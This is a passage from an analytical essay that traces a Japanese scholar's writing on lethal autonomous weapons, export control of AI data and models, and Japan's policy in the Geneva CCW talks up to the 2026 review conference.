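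He then turned to the second CCW meeting, held in April 2015, which had 30 speakers, up from 18 the year before (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015). The Diplomat's *Clash of Killer Robots?* places Sato at the 2014 meeting but does not name him among the Japanese participants in 2015, so he may have followed the second meeting from Japan. He wrote that the meeting had distinguished drones from LAWS, much as he had distinguished unmanned from automated weapons in 2014.

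Sato wrote that there was broad opposition to turning the technology into weapons, and added "fear of future potential" in brackets. He noted that some participants at the April meeting had spoken against a ban. Both remarks describe other people's views and do not show whether Sato himself supported a ban.

Sato mentioned "the problem of technology gaps" alongside the security policies of different states. He did not explain it, but gaps are a problem for the 2014 scheme too, because states that are ahead benefit from maintaining them and a state that is behind may suspect that any restriction is meant to keep it there. India had asked in Geneva for stronger controls that would not widen the technology gap between states.

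Sato also listed the possibility of indiscriminate mass killing and the technical reliability of measures to prevent it. This does not necessarily mean that he had changed his mind since 2014, when "low in destructiveness" referred to the unmanned weapons of the day. But if LAWS could kill on that scale, they would belong with the highly destructive weapons in his scheme. The aim would then change from transparency to keeping others from catching up, which states without the technology would resent.

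He took a list of the relevant abilities from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It includes face recognition, mapping and coordinated attack planning. An official could reasonably refuse a licence for attack-planning software, but face recognition and mapping have many civilian buyers, so restricting them would affect ordinary trade.

The outline ends with the tasks for export control, the first of which is the choice "arms race or non-proliferation". Export control can help if the main danger is that more states or armed groups will acquire autonomous weapons, but it does little about a race between countries that can already build them. Sato listed "regimes" and "lessons of arms control and disarmament" underneath, but did not say which danger he thought was greater.

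## Human control, algorithms and data, 2017 to 2026

Sato's 2017 to 2019 research project on innovation and international security produced the "killer robots" essay. NII also credits the project with articles on export control and on data in international politics, the talk on the dispute with South Korea, and a 2020 piece on the coronavirus crisis. Autonomous weapons were therefore one of several topics, and Sato was increasingly interested in the software and data inside these weapons.

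According to The Diplomat, Sato returned to Geneva for the second meeting of the GGE, on 9 April 2018, and took part with Japan's ambassador Nobushige Takamizawa and officials from the foreign and defence ministries. He had been an invited speaker in 2014, but no statement by him at the 2018 meeting is known.

### AI as an "enabler"

The fullest account of Sato's views on military AI comes from a talk he gave two months later. *AIに関わる安全保障技術をめぐる世界の潮流* (2018) ("World trends in security technology involving AI"), a programme entry from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, lists him as a guest at a public session on 5 June with Kentaro Minami, a Foreign Ministry official who worked on the LAWS talks. The subject was topical, as more than 3,000 Google employees had asked the company that April to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to sort through images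 and other intelligence.

The society's ethics committee published a summary of the session, 人工知能学会 (2018). Sato told the audience that AI would not lead to killer robots like the Terminator. He called AI an "enabler" that makes existing weapon systems more accurate and faster, in everything from logistics to managing the battlefield.

He explained this with NATO's targeting cycle, in which forces find a target, fix its position, track it, select it, strike it and assess the result. Fast computing helps at every step, but each step needs different technology. Finding a target requires software that detects and identifies objects, while assessing the result requires software that can recommend a second strike.

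This makes regulation harder. A rule that a soldier must press the button covers only the strike, but the soldier may be pressing it because software found the target, identified it and put it at the top of a list. Minami told the same session that states had not settled where in the cycle a human must be involved.

Sato questioned whether people could keep meaningful control at each step as combat became faster. He thought automation was unavoidable in defence against attacks that might come at any time and in any form. His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli system that detects incoming attacks and intercepts them automatically. He added that some defensive systems automatically strike the enemy's position when they pick up hostile signals, and that nobody had settled whether these count as LAWS.

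Iron Dome is the easy case because it shoots at rockets. A system that strikes back at the source of an attack may kill people there, and the need to respond quickly is not evidence that it has selected the right target.

Sato described Project Maven as closer to intelligence work than to military activity. This is debatable, since by his own account finding a target is the first step towards attacking it. He argued more convincingly that the data processing itself was no different from ordinary commercial work, apart from the choice of data. Companies develop much of AI for civilian purposes, and he noted that terrorists might use it too.

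### Disarmament and humanitarian law

In his outline for JAIST on 9 March 2019, Sato listed the problems of debating LAWS within the framework of humanitarian law. Underneath he wrote "disarmament" and "humanity", each in quotation marks, but did not explain the problems.

A weapon that complies with international humanitarian law can still undermine the aims of arms control. Humanitarian law governs conduct in war, requiring armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Arms control and disarmament are also supposed to make wars less likely and to slow arms races. Suppose two rival navies deploy autonomous boats that attack only warships, far from any civilians. The boats might comply with humanitarian law, but a false alarm could start a war before either government knew about it. States that discussed only humanitarian law could easily overlook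 this danger and the spread of weapons that had concerned Sato in 2014.

States had chosen the CCW partly to avoid this problem. Minami explained that the official debate began in the UN Human Rights Council, where some people feared that members would neglect security. Yasuhito Fukui of the Hiroshima Peace Institute said in *自立型致死性兵器システム(LAWS)を巡る国際的規制の現状と課題*, a talk at the same JAIST meeting, that the GGE's 2018 guiding principles do mention proliferation. Under the principles, states should consider the risk when they develop or acquire a weapon, but there is no limit on sales.

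### Control over design and operation

Sato also wrote that the object of control was "design" and "operation". With Iron Dome, engineers decide in advance what the system should treat as an incoming rocket. Commanders decide where to put the launchers, when to switch the system on and who may stop it. There is little time to think once a rocket is in the air, so people must make most of their decisions beforehand.

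Rules on design can keep a dangerous weapon from reaching the battlefield, but they are hard to verify because two drones that look identical can run different software, and an army can replace that software overnight. Limits on operation, such as keeping a weapon within a certain area or switching it off after an hour, are easier for soldiers to understand and for outsiders to observe, but an army that is losing may ignore them. The GGE's principles cover both stages. They require human responsibility throughout a weapon's life cycle and make risk assessment part of design, development, testing and deployment. Sato did not record a preference between rules on design and limits on operation.

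Machine learning complicates the idea of design. Programmers train the software to recognize a soldier from many examples, usually labelled by people, rather than writing out a rule. If the labellers marked every man carrying a long object as a fighter, the software might identify farmers with tools as targets. An inspector checking such a weapon's design would need to know about the training data as well as the code.

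This may be why Sato's next group of headings concerns information and algorithms. He connected big data with the attack cycle and described data labelling as a problem of human capital, presumably because labelling military images takes people who can interpret them. He also distinguished AI's potential uses for an army from its reliability.

### Why data became an export control question

Suppose a company wants its delivery drones to land safely at night. It collects a million thermal images, pays people to mark every person, animal and vehicle in them, and uses them to train a model that helps the drones keep away from people. An armed drone could use the same model to find people. A foreign buyer would need only a copy of the model, or of the labelled images to train its own, and not the company's drones or cameras.

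Export control works best when officials can list an item and stop it at the border. But an employee can send a model abroad in minutes, and a visiting engineer can study it in the company's office and take the knowledge out of the country without any shipment. The government could list the labelled images, though a definition broad enough to cover them might also cover a huge amount of ordinary business data.

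Several of Sato's headings concern this kind of problem. He listed the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that need controls. He noted the stage before a technology goes on a control list, and the control of technology that nobody plans to export. He also asked what methods existed besides lists.

Other headings concern the information that companies such as Alibaba and Rakuten collect, who owns it and how it might serve national security. Sato listed the difficulties of state control over information, then China's model of public order and the comforts and problems of a surveillance society. He did not explain the connection. One possibility is that a government wanting to keep sensitive data from foreign rivals must first find out what data companies hold, and could then use that knowledge to watch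 its own citizens.

Sato also asked how people might use unreliable AI, and he treated this question as part of the spread of AI. He may have meant that an armed group might accept a model that an army might reject, such as one that misidentifies one target in ten. If so, restricting only the best technology would not be enough.

In late 2019, Kazuto Suzuki, then JAIST's president, wrote in *Gaikō* that he doubted governments could contain AI at all, because private companies now led innovation and no government could fully control the movement of money and people. He expected the United States to use ECRA selectively, for example by allowing exports of a technology to Japan but not to China. He nevertheless advised governments to assume that technology would leak, and to work out which technologies were critical and how to stay ahead if others obtained them.

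Sato's essay 「キラー・ロボット」をめぐる技術革新と倫理 ("Technological innovation and ethics concerning 'killer robots'") appeared in the same issue, on pages 98 to 103. NII lists the title but no abstract, so its record doesn't show what he argued.

### The dispute over a ban

In September 2019, Human Rights Watch urged Japan to help negotiate a treaty banning killer robots. Japan often said that it had no plans to acquire such weapons and that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force, but it had not joined the 29 countries calling for a ban. Human Rights Watch argued that international law was written for humans and needed strengthening to deal with machines. A treaty requiring meaningful human control would in effect ban weapons that lack it. Russia considered it premature to discuss the dangers before anyone had produced the weapons, but Human Rights Watch replied that preventing their use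 would be much harder once they existed.

It also reminded Japan of its support for the treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. Japan's membership in both shows that it can join a ban without the United States, which belongs to neither. The treaties are less helpful for defining autonomous weapons, because a landmine is a familiar object, while an autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software.

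Fukui recommended a political declaration instead of a treaty because nobody had agreed on a definition of LAWS. Japan usually carries out disarmament treaties through laws with criminal penalties, which must define the offence precisely. He also wanted to protect existing defences such as ships' close-in anti-missile guns. Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty would partly avoid the need to define LAWS, but negotiators would still have to agree on how much human control is "meaningful".

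Sato is not known to have argued for or against a ban treaty, and his 2019 outline leaves the question open. His remarks on automatic defences identify a problem that the drafters of a ban would have to solve, but they do not show that he opposes one, since a treaty could exempt systems that fire only at incoming rockets and missiles.

### Japan's policy and the Geneva talks to 2026

By the time of Fukui's talk, Japan's prime minister had repeated in parliament the country's 2014 pledge not to develop fully autonomous weapons. Fukui considered this important because a senior official's unilateral declaration can bind a state under international law.

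Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained the government's policy in more detail in its *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024). Japan wanted states to prohibit both weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. It favoured restrictions on other weapons, especially on the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

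But Japan wanted "effective rules" rather than a legally binding treaty, and it wanted them agreed by consensus with the technologically advanced states taking part. It also wanted the talks to cover weapon systems rather than particular technologies, to avoid discouraging civilian innovation. This would leave the export of algorithms and data to other rules, although Japan wanted militaries to reduce bias and monitor systems that keep learning.

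Japan's Ministry of Defense then wrote rules for its own research and development. Its paper *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) classes a system as high-risk if the AI's output affects functions with destructive capabilities. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, which must confirm that the system is not a fully autonomous lethal weapon without human involvement. A technical review covers areas including reliability, safety and whether operators understand the system. The guideline applies to weapons during development, so it mostly concerns control over their design.

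Japan is buying many more unmanned systems. The Strategist's *Japan is pushing hard on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes Shield, a US$640 million plan for coastal defence with small attack drones and unmanned surface and underwater vessels, initially around the southern islands near Taiwan. Spending on unmanned defence would rise from 100 billion to 1 trillion yen under the five-year projections. One reason is cost, since sending fighters to meet a Chinese aircraft can cost Japan up to 5 million yen each time, while a Chinese drone costs about 70,000 yen an hour to fly.

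Shield will probably make Japan's promise harder to keep, because a force with thousands of drones is unlikely to have a pilot for each. It does not by itself break the promise, since unmanned weapons can still have a human pilot. In 2018 Sato said that ideally a person would steer each system separately, but that in practice distant drones would need to communicate with one another autonomously.

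The CCW talks came up for decision in November 2026 at a review conference of the treaty's members in Geneva. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the treaty's members to begin negotiating an instrument on LAWS. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

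However, the CCW works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how treaty supporters weakened their text during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the supporters had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the reference. Løvold favours a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

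The GGE will now meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. Its task is to write an instrument by consensus and recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding. The conference also endorsed elements that the GGE had agreed on in September. These cover both operation and design, and include a responsible chain of human command, limits on targets, time and area, and measures against bias in data and AI models. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that behave unpredictably.

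日本時事新聞 found no statement by Japan in the conference's published documents. The newspaper defended Japan's preference for consensus, arguing that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. This is a serious objection to a treaty among willing states, but consensus has not restrained those neighbours either and has produced no new prohibition in twelve years of talks.

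### The 2025 chapter and the data governance project

Sato wrote about LAWS again in *軍縮問題入門* ("Introduction to disarmament issues"), a 2025 textbook edited by the Japan Association of Disarmament Studies and published by Toshindo. He shares credit for the chapter with Saito (齊藤孝祐) and Moriyama (森山隆), and NII does not show who wrote which part.

Sato's data governance project runs until 2028. Its title translates as "The geoeconomics of data governance: how is physical infrastructure converted into geoeconomic power?" Geoeconomics is the use of economic means for strategic ends, and the infrastructure presumably includes data centres and undersea cables. In the 2019 outline Sato had asked who owns data and why anyone should protect it, and in 2020 he published an article on data and international politics. The new title concerns the power a country can gain from the equipment that stores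 and carries data, and does not mention weapons.
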